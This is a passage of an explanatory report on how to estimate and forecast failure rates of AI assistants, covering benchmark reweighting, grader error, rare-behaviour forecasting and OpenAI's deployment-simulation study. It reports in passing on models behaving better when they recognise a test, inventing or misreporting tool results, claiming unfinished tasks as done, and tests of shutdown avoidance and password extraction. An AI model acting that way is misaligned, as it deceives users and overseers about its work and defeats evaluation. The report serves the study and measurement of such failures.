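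When Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling hazard. In the older of METR's two data releases, all five of the strongest agents showed signs of a rising hazard, even when the test used only runs started at different times. In the newer release, only three of the five agents with enough data showed such signs on the same test, and none of ten did when the test was limited to tasks that METR had timed with people. The test assumes that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. If long tasks are harder in other ways, the same pattern can appear without any change in hazard during a task.

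Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a reason to doubt that assumption. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily outside that range. A minute of human work is therefore an uneven unit of exposure. They also call it "certainly wrong" to treat results as independent given task length. According to Ruiqi Zhao, they observed that when an agent repeated a task, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under independence. An agent's overall success rate is therefore largely an average over tasks it can nearly always do and tasks it almost never can.

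Experiments that lengthen a single task avoid the problem of mixed difficulty. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B nearly always got the first step right, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. The researchers then edited the conversation history to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors a model's earlier replies contained, the less accurate it was at turn 100. Here a failure makes the next one more likely, as in the billing conversation that goes wrong and stays wrong. Models that reason at length before answering were largely free of this effect, so it may matter less for the strongest current systems.

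*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant failure rate per step fitted better than the two alternatives tested. But accuracy per step also fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which a constant rate can't explain. On a task that required following a hidden chain with a tool, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 100% of attempts at 4 steps, 67% at 8 and 27% at 16. A constant rate that gave 67% at 8 steps would give 82% at 4 and 45% at 16.

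Mittal's forecasts for longer tasks are less convincing. Mittal gives a mean success rate of 61% per step and projects 42% success on 8-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The 42% could be right if Mittal averaged separate projections for strong and weak models, because the strong ones would supply nearly all the successes on long tasks. This is the mixture problem again, and it is why an average rate per step should not be used in the formula for a whole task.

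### Forecasting incidents from volume

People often forecast incidents by multiplying a rate per query by the number of queries, as Broadwater did. This gives the expected number of failures even if failures depend on one another, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. For the 1,000 conversations in the first table, the expected number is about 200, however the failures cluster.

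For this to work, the rate has to be the average over the queries in the forecast. A rate from last year's customers may not hold if the company doubles its traffic by opening the service to a new country. The configuration can also change with volume. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes operators who save money by shortening inputs, reusing stored answers or falling back on weaker models, all of which can reduce accuracy without triggering an alarm. Customers who get a bad answer also often ask again, which adds more of the kind of queries the assistant handles badly.

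An expected number of failures is also easy to mistake for a probability. At a failure rate of 1% per query, customers who send 200 queries average two failures each, but if failures are independent, about 13% of these customers would have none.

Failures can cluster in very different ways and still have the same expected number. Suppose the billing assistant answers 20,000 queries a day and fails on one in 10,000, an average of two failures a day. If the failures are independent, a day with more than ten should occur less than once in 300 years. But if they all come from policy files that are out of date on one day in a hundred, the same average means about 200 failures on that day and none on the other 99.

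Even slight dependence between queries matters at this scale because it multiplies the variance of the daily count, a measure of how widely the count spreads around its average. The multiplier is calculated in the same way as the factor that reduced the value of the 2,000 test answers, but with the number of queries in a day instead of the number in one conversation. With 20,000 queries and an average correlation of 0.001 between them, the variance is 21 times what it would be if the queries were independent.

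Clustering can help or harm the company. Staff will soon notice 200 identical mistakes and can correct them all with one email, while 200 unrelated mistakes over three months may go undetected. But 200 customers ringing on the same morning could overwhelm the phone line.

Measuring severity requires information beyond the failure count. Zhao treats the probability of failure, the rate of events and the expected severity as different quantities to estimate. For example, two services could each have ten failures per 1,000 conversations. If the first service's failures are all clumsy replies, but one of the second's is the disclosure of a stranger's account, the second is much worse. One could give each kind of failure a severity score and calculate the average per conversation, but that average would not show whether the harm comes from many small failures or a rare disaster.

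### Which system the rate describes

A failure rate can describe the bare model, the configured service, or the service with its users and safeguards. Suppose the billing assistant drafts a wrong deadline in 3% of conversations. An automatic check against the policy file stops two-thirds of these drafts, so 1% of customers receive a wrong deadline. Half of those customers notice that it conflicts with their bill and ring the company, which leaves 0.5% who act on it. All three figures are correct, and a vendor, the company and a consumer group might each quote a different one.

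The company can't reliably calculate the last figure from separate tests of the parts. A check that catches two-thirds of errors in general may catch far fewer of the plausible ones that this model tends to make. Zhao therefore argues that the accuracy of the replies cannot show how reliable a workflow is when it also includes retrieval, tools or human review.

Settings outside the weights can also change the count of failures. Yang and Hou (2026) studied one such setting, the limit on reply length, in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*. They gave 150 maths questions and 150 multiple-choice science questions to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of the 450 Qwen maths replies and 5 of the 300 DeepSeek ones were cut off before reaching a final answer. When Yang and Hou raised the limit for DeepSeek to 8,192 tokens, no DeepSeek maths reply was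 cut off. No multiple-choice reply was cut off at either limit, so the effect of the setting depended on the kind of question.

An operator who counts every cut-off reply as a failure would have recorded five fewer such failures from DeepSeek after raising the output limit. With the higher limit, three of the five replies reached a right answer and two a wrong one, according to the automatic scoring. But five cases are few, and DeepSeek's overall accuracy in maths rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Yang and Hou did not run the Qwen models on the maths questions at the higher limit, so it is unknown how many of those models' 49 cut-off replies would have reached an answer.

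The difference between a missing answer and a wrong one matters to users. A customer can see that a reply has stopped in the middle and ask the assistant to continue, but a complete reply with the wrong deadline looks just like a correct one.

The same study shows how much the grader can affect a comparison of models. Under automatic scoring with the lower limit, DeepSeek was 7.9 percentage points behind Qwen in maths. Three language models then reviewed answers that the scoring might have wrongly rejected. When Yang and Hou accepted only unanimous verdicts, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. But the review covered 93% of the rejected DeepSeek answers and only 31% of the rejected Qwen answers, so the reversal doesn't establish which models are better at maths.

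Vinay goes further and says failures in applications of language models are failures of systems, not of models. That overstates a good point. Vinay's list of 15 kinds of failure includes broken tools and lost conversation history, which clearly belong to the system. But it also includes false statements and contradictions that occur even when the prompt is correct, which Vinay attributes to the model's internal workings. When the assistant misreads a correct policy document, it would be odd to deny that the model contributed to the error, and the company may want to replace the model.

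### Whether safety is a property of the model

Safety researchers disagree about whether to assess a system in its context of use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers traditionally do so, considering, for example, the roads and speed limits for a self-driving car. But work on the most advanced AI models typically looks at dangers that aren't tied to a particular application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

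*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningful only if they specify a context. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or file, which the criminal doesn't have to show to the model. The model therefore lacks the information to tell phishing from honest email, and the only way to make it refuse all phishing is to make it refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

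The argument works well for harms that depend on facts hidden from the model. The essay limits it mostly to misuse and says that it applies less strongly to accidents. The essay also accepts that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are wrong however they are used. It sets aside the harm people suffer by relying on mistaken legal or medical advice, where it says studying models makes sense. The essay is therefore not an argument against measuring how often a model gives wrong answers.

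In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Cullen's claim is about where to intervene, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with what one can judge from the model alone. A developer can sensibly train a model to refuse certain requests and still not know how safe a service built on it will be. Both sides agree that developers should train models to refuse in at least some cases.

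The best argument for testing models on their own is that one model often serves many products. A model that tends to overlook exceptions in long contracts will probably do so in every service that gives it long contracts, and it would be wasteful for each operator to discover this separately. The company with the billing assistant and the legal assistant could test once whether the model can extract a deadline from a document, then test each service only for what differs, such as how customers phrase their questions.

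Some capabilities also stay with the model wherever it is used. If testers get a model to break into a well-defended computer network, every service that uses the model may have the same ability unless safeguards outside the model block it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can remove those safeguards. Testers can show that a model *can* do something without knowing how people usually use it, because an attacker chooses the input. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend such tests as an early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do. A successful break-in proves that the model can do it with the tools and prompts supplied, but after a failed attempt, someone with better tools or more patience might still succeed.

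Products that share a model can also fail together. If a developer updates a model and the new version misreads dates, the billing desk, the legal department and thousands of other services may start failing in the same week. The likelihood of this can't be worked out from each operator's own failure rate, even if every operator has measured its rate correctly. An operator who uses a second copy of the model to check the first takes a similar risk, because the copy may make the same mistake, as Ariane 5's back-up unit did.

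## From a benchmark score to a failure rate per query

Before the billing assistant launches, the company has no record of how it does with customers, but it does have benchmark scores for the model. Someone may reason that the model fails 10% of a benchmark's items, so the assistant will fail on 10% of customers' queries. That follows only if several unstated premises are true:

1. The items resemble customers' queries and come in the same proportions.
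2. The grader applies the customers' standard.
3. The testers used the same configuration as the service.
4. The items are no more familiar to the model than customers' queries are.
5. The model behaves in tests as it does in use.

Let T(x) be the probability that a test item is x. Apart from chance, the benchmark's failure rate is

F(T) = the sum, over all inputs x, of T(x) × q(x).

The company wants F(P), which uses the customers' profile P(x) in place of T(x). If only the proportions are wrong, the benchmark has measured the right values of q(x) but averaged them with the wrong weights, which simple arithmetic can often correct. But if the grader, the configuration, the model's familiarity with the items or its behaviour differs between the benchmark and customers' use, the values of q(x) are themselves wrong, and reweighting won't correct them.

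### Why test items differ from real queries

Developers test AI systems to find faults they can fix and to decide whether a system is good enough to use. Zhao compares the first purpose to driving lessons and the second to a driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go wrong, so the number of mistakes per lesson would exaggerate how badly the learner drives to work. In Zhao's view, benchmarks made up of difficult, hand-picked tasks are closer to the lessons. Benchmark designers have a good reason to choose hard tasks, because a benchmark that every model passes can't rank models. But failure rates on hard tasks will usually overstate how often a model fails on everyday requests.

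A benchmark can also understate an assistant's failure rate if it leaves out the kinds of messages the assistant often gets wrong. Benchmark items tend to be tidy, with a complete question, correct spelling and an answer that exists. Customers, however, send fragments and blurred screenshots, and they ask about refunds for charges that the company never made.

Both errors can occur in the same benchmark and cancel out, so the score is about right by luck. A new model that did better on the hard items would then score higher without helping customers much.

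### Reweighting the results

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, half of them easy and half hard, and the model fails 1% of the easy items and 20% of the hard ones. It fails 105 items in all, or 10.5%. If 98% of customers' queries are easy, the failure rate in use is

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.4%.

Another way to get this result is to weight each failure by P(x) / T(x), the frequency of that kind of input in use divided by its frequency in the test.

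| Kind of query | Items | Failures | Share of real queries | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 5 | 98% | 1.96 | 9.8 |
| Hard | 500 | 100 | 2% | 0.04 | 4.0 |

The weighted failures add up to 13.8 in 1,000, or about 1.4%. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. Zhao points out that it lets one round of testing serve both purposes, because testers can try failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then weight the results to estimate the rate in use.

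The 1.4% estimate is less precise than one might expect from a test of 1,000 items, because it depends mostly on the five failures among the easy items. If the model had failed eight of them, the estimate would be 2.0%, whereas three more failures on hard items would hardly have changed it. To improve the estimate, the company should test more easy items, even though they would be of little use for ranking models. Testing more hard items is worthwhile when such items cause most of the failures in use, as messages about double charges do for the billing assistant.

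Reweighting also needs a weaker form of the first premise. The proportions no longer have to match, but the items of each kind must still be typical of real queries of that kind, including in their wording. The company could sort queries into narrower kinds, but it would have fewer test results for each.

### A limit that needs less knowledge of the profile

A company that doesn't know its profile well enough to calculate weights may still be able to put a limit on them. Suppose that no input is more than r times as common in use as in the test, so P(x) is at most r × T(x) for every x. Each term in the sum for F(P) is then at most r times the matching term in the sum for F(T), and therefore

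F(P) is at most r × F(T).

In the example, easy queries are 1.96 times as common in use as in the test, and hard queries are much less common. So r is 1.96, and the failure rate in use can't be more than 1.96 × 10.5%, or 20.6%. This limit is about 15 times the actual rate because it allows for every failure having been on an easy item. The limit is more useful when the test rate is low. If a configuration fails 0.1% of the time in testing and r is 3, it will fail at most 0.3% of the time in use, for every group of users whose profile meets the condition.

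F(T) is the true failure rate on inputs drawn as the test draws them. A benchmark score only estimates it, so a careful assessor would use the top of the estimate's margin of error when calculating this limit. A benchmark is also a fixed list that will not contain most customers' messages word for word, so the comparison has to be between kinds of input, again assuming that the items of each kind are typical.

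### Inputs the test never included

If a test has no inputs of a certain kind, T(x) is zero for that kind. Weighting then can't correct the estimate, because there are no results to weight, and no value of r is large enough for the limit to apply.

Suppose 1% of the company's traffic consists of messages with screenshots, which the benchmark doesn't include. The other 99% has the same mix of easy and hard queries as before and fails 1.4% of the time. The assistant might handle every screenshot correctly or fail on all of them, so the test results are compatible with any overall failure rate from about 1.4% to 2.4%. Testing more easy and hard items would not narrow that range.

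The company could ignore the screenshots if it only had to show a failure rate below 5%, but not if the limit were 2%. Filling the gap takes little work once somebody has noticed it. If the company tests 50 typical screenshots and the assistant fails on 10, the failure rate for screenshots is probably between 10% and 34%, which adds only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate.

Noticing the gap is harder, because a list of test items doesn't show what is missing from it. The company could run a small pilot and read what people send. A random sample of 200 messages has an 87% chance of including a kind of message that makes up 1% of traffic, but only a 2% chance of including a kind that makes up one message in 10,000.

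### Problems that reweighting cannot fix

#### The wrong grader

If an answer key accepts a bare "sixty days", a model that always gives that answer has a measured failure rate of 0% on the item, even if the company's lawyers would count every one of those answers as a failure. Reweighting the item can't correct this, because zero times any weight is zero. If the company kept the outputs, it can usually fix the problem without rerunning the test by having someone regrade them by the lawyers' standard.

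A grader can also apply the right standard but make mistakes, and these matter most when failures are rare. If a grader catches 90% of real failures but also rejects 2% of good replies, a service with a true failure rate of 1% will appear to fail 2.9% of the time. More test items won't reduce this error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against the common practice of calculating statistics directly from the raw scores of language-model graders. Its software offers a correction called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, people regrade a random sample of the outputs, and the assessor adjusts the overall rate by the average difference between the two sets of grades. If the model grader marks 4% of all replies as failures, and its failure rate in the sample is one percentage point higher than the people's, the corrected rate is 3%. The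 correction relies on the people applying the users' standard, and a small sample leaves it uncertain.

#### A different configuration

If the testers used the bare model, the operator can normally run the benchmark again on the configured service.

Testers sometimes set a model's temperature to zero to get steadier scores, but this can change the failure rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it and gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from one-third to one across a set of true-or-false questions. At the normal temperature, the model gets a third of its answers wrong on average. At temperature zero, it always gives the answer it finds more probable, which is wrong for only a quarter of the questions. The test would therefore understate the failure rate of a service that runs at the normal temperature.

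#### Familiar items

Benchmark questions and answers circulate on the web, so a model may have been trained on them. Suppose a model would fail 12% of a benchmark's items if they were all new to it, but it has memorised the answers to a quarter of them, spread evenly over easy and hard. It will fail only 9%. Assessors who don't know which items the model memorised can't remove them, but they can write new items of the same kind and difficulty, keep them private, and see whether the model does worse on them.

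Having test items in the training text makes the score misleading only if that text covers them better than it covers the queries the service will get. The training text probably also included many of the questions that customers ask most often.

#### Different behaviour in tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use. The test results then don't record the behaviour the company wants to know about, so regrading or reweighting them can't reveal it. The company would need tests that the model can't distinguish from real traffic, or observations of the service in use.

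### What error bars add

Even if all five premises are true, a benchmark gives only an approximate failure rate because it contains a limited number of items. Miller treats those items as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions and asks how much the score would vary from one draw to another. The usual measure is the standard error. For a failure rate s on n independent items, each marked pass or fail, it is

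the square root of s × (1 − s) / n.

With 1,000 items and a failure rate of 10%, the standard error is just under one percentage point. A 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, runs from about 8% to 12%.

In Miller's analysis, allowing for dependence between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. Asking each question several times reduces only the uncertainty from random variation in a model's answers. In an example where difficulty varies evenly from certain failure to certain success, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. When two models have taken the same test, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both, so this usually estimates the difference between the models more precisely than treating their scores as independent.

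These methods can keep people from reading too much into small differences. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the standard formula can understate the uncertainty in small tests. Its intervals assume that averages follow a bell curve, which works well for thousands of items. If a model passes all 50 items of a small benchmark, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the model could never fail. But a model with a true failure rate of nearly 6% would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 50.

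Small tests are common for agents, because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. For such cases, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a Bayesian model that, like HIP-LLM, sorts results into levels. The model uses *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of related groups, and further if the group has few results. An agent that fails both its attempts at one kind of task but usually succeeds at similar tasks would therefore get an estimated failure rate below 100%.

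The follow-up paper *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with three simpler ones. On an agent benchmark, this approach's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap, the best-known alternative that allows for groups. But if one kind of task is much harder for the agent than the rest, pooling will make it look easier than it is until there are enough results of that kind to outweigh the others.

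#### A precise answer for the wrong population

None of this determines whose queries the rate describes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues object that neither Miller nor HiBayES models the operational profile, and that both implicitly assume the test data represent it. This is more a limit than a mistake in Miller's paper, because it takes no position on the merits of particular benchmarks and describes the aim as measuring an underlying skill. Luettgau and colleagues claim more for HiBayES, saying that its estimates let people generalise more confidently to new contexts, including real deployments.

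In an example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, failed about 53% of 1,257 coding items and 16% of 6,768 reading items, which they class as reasoning. Pooling all the items gives a failure rate of 22%, which is low mainly because there are more reading items. Luettgau and colleagues rightly reject that figure, and their method puts the overall rate midway between the two subjects, at roughly a third. But the midpoint also assumes a usage profile, in which half of a person's requests are for coding. A programmer who uses the model for coding 90% of the time should expect a failure rate of 49%, even if every coding request is just like the test's.

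More data can make the mistake harder to notice. If the company ran a million items, half easy and half hard, it would get a failure rate of 10.5% with a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point. That interval is correct for an even mix of easy and hard questions, but the company's customers mostly ask easy ones and would still see failures 1.4% of the time.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

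Some failures are so rare that even a perfectly representative test can miss them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of one prompt in a hundred million that makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred.

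*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller test. The method measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour, rather than recording only whether each reply was bad. This is q(x) with that behaviour as the only failure. Even if no reply in the test was bad, some queries will have been more likely than others to produce a bad one, and the highest probabilities help predict what a larger set of queries would produce.

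The forecast relies on a regular pattern in those highest probabilities. As the number of queries grows, the logarithm of the highest probability one expects to see shrinks towards zero at a steady rate. The numbers in this illustration are invented:

| Number of queries | Highest probability one would expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
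| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The measured probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. If that pattern continues, the next exponents are −2.67 and −1.78, which give the forecasts. In practice, Jones and colleagues converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores. They justify the straight line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for maxima such as record floods.

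They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, calculated on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

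The method did better at forecasting how many queries would exceed a given probability. These forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the bell curve's were off by a factor of 2,000 or more. In another experiment, the researchers varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average.

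Most of the chemical and biological experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence or keyword, which can be calculated without generating any replies. This is a narrow measure of whether the model would give someone useful instructions, since it could word the same instructions in many ways. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 10,000 queries, in which they generated replies and searched them for a keyword. In that experiment, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average.

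#### Measuring rare replies more cheaply

Measuring a tiny probability directly takes a very large number of replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced that number by applying importance sampling to a model's replies instead of its inputs. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful reply 100 times as often, each occurrence counts as one-hundredth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than repeatedly sampling the original model. As with test items, the sampling must leave no gaps, so the unsafe version must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can.

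Their results also suggest that a test with one reply per query can miss many queries that sometimes get a harmful reply. The most probable reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

Angell and colleagues report that they accurately predicted the average and worst risk on untested queries by combining their measurements with extreme value theory. But they found that rewording a query, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A forecast based on one set of wordings may therefore be badly wrong for people who phrase the same requests differently.

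#### The assumption about who is asking

Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in the test and in use come from the same distribution. Their method extrapolates only to more queries of the same sort, and they say they did not study cases where the two distributions differ. They add that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it.

Even with a single distribution, the forecast can be wrong if a dangerous kind of query is rare. If one query in 5,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of including none, and the straight line will then describe only the ordinary queries. A million queries in use would include about 200 dangerous ones, which could be far above the line. This is the screenshot problem again, except that even a random sample would usually miss the gap.

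Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method also fails on real prompts. They took chatbot users' prompts that are marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection, and calculated the chance that a model's reply to each would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest chance was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from very small to medium-sized. In an example they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest chance among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues usually extrapolated much further than that, to sets of queries more than ten times as large as the ones they started from. The result shows that the straight line can't be taken for granted outside the artificial queries on which Jones and colleagues tested it. But an offensive opening word is a minor failure and the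 prompts come from one collection, so the method may not fail for every kind of harm.

In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum gave models a secret password and measured how likely various tricks were to extract it. When they used only the mildest family of tricks to forecast results for the other families, the average squared error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two profiles can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different worst cases once there are enough queries. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up one in a billion test queries and one in a million real ones, the profiles hardly differ overall, but r is 1,000.

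The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in artificial settings and by about 3 on the toxic prompts. The largest model trained this way was small by current standards, and the training requires risk scores for a large set of inputs like those the model will receive.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model responds with extremely long or repetitive text to prompts that a program assembles from random numbers. This artificial distribution of prompts is not meant to match real use. Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare responses in steps. If one prompt in ten produces a reply above a certain length, and one in ten of *those* prompts produces a reply above a greater length, then one prompt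 in a hundred produces a reply above the greater length. This method let them estimate small probabilities with as few as 200 queries, for models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompt distribution as well as the model, so Eshra and colleagues present them as a common reference for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

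An operator that wants a forecast for its own users needs queries from those users. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their method to a running service and updating the forecast as queries arrive. The billing company could do this from the first day of a pilot, as long as it recalculated whenever it opened the service to new customers.

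## How well test rates have predicted rates in use

To find out how well a test predicts failures in use, someone has to forecast a failure rate before a model's release and measure it the same way afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for successive versions of the model behind ChatGPT, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They counted misbehaviour, such as harassment or inventing the result of a search, but not ordinary wrong answers.

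### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in service. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment meant to resemble the live service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
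4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader marks a sample of the new model's real replies.

The forecast therefore combines the new model's failure probabilities with the old model's operational profile. The billing company could do the same before replacing its assistant's model, by having the new model answer the questions customers asked last month.

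The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes for the last three of these releases, in 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven categories cover harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine cover deception, such as the model claiming to have finished a task it has not done.

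The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the best evidence, because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. But even the GPT-5.4 forecasts don't quite match the paper's title. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, but replaced it on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. They didn't look at the outcomes until 21 April.

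Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common with the new model as with the old one. The other uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The collection covers nine of the 20 categories. To turn scores on these prompts into a rate for GPT-5.4, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the scores and observed rates of the three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so this baseline may understate how well the prompts can predict those rates.

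### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

The simulation and Challenging Prompts both made predictions about the direction of change in 27 cases, covering nine categories in each of three releases. In 13 of these cases, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times. Across all 20 categories, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of large changes.

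Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were in extremism. Every model had a perfect score there, so the scores predicted no change, but the observed rate rose or fell by a factor of between 2.5 and 18 at each release. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The extremism cases still count as misses, because a benchmark that every model passes can't be used to predict a rise in the rate. But they are a sign that the prompts had become too easy, which is a different problem from predicting a change in the wrong direction.

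Only 4 of the 13 large changes concern GPT-5.4, so most of the 92% comes from forecasts that the researchers reconstructed after the fact.

### Predicting the rate itself

Predicting how often a model will misbehave is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
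| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase nobody could have inferred from GPT-5.2's rate alone. But calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something, occurred at 21 times the forecast rate.

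Across all three releases, forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might get a forecast of 15 or 6.7. It adds that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

These figures are less impressive than they seem, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87, and the median error is about 1.5 either way.

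The team's preregistered comparison gave a similar result. Its loss measures how improbable each forecast makes the observed count, so lower is better. The simulation had a lower loss than the old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). Common behaviours weigh most in this measure, and three of the categories in the table largely decided the result. The simulation did much better than the old rates on tool results, but its worse forecasts for untrue facts and calculator hacking together outweighed that improvement.

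Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes. However, the old rate is bound to be a poor predictor in categories selected because their rates changed, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

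The simulation had a lower loss than Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories and a lower average loss (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmed, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a figure for GPT-5.2. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, which is a reason to trust the reporting.

The simulation predicts changes better than levels partly because it has some constant biases. If it produces too little harassment for both the old model and the new one, comparing the two largely cancels the bias. A developer could therefore multiply the old model's observed rate by the change the simulation predicts. For the nine categories Challenging Prompts covers, this would have given an average error of about 1.4 for GPT-5.4, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.6 for the old rates. Nine categories are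 too few to establish that the combination is better, and it would need testing on forecasts made in advance.

### Errors from the environment and from the mix of conversations

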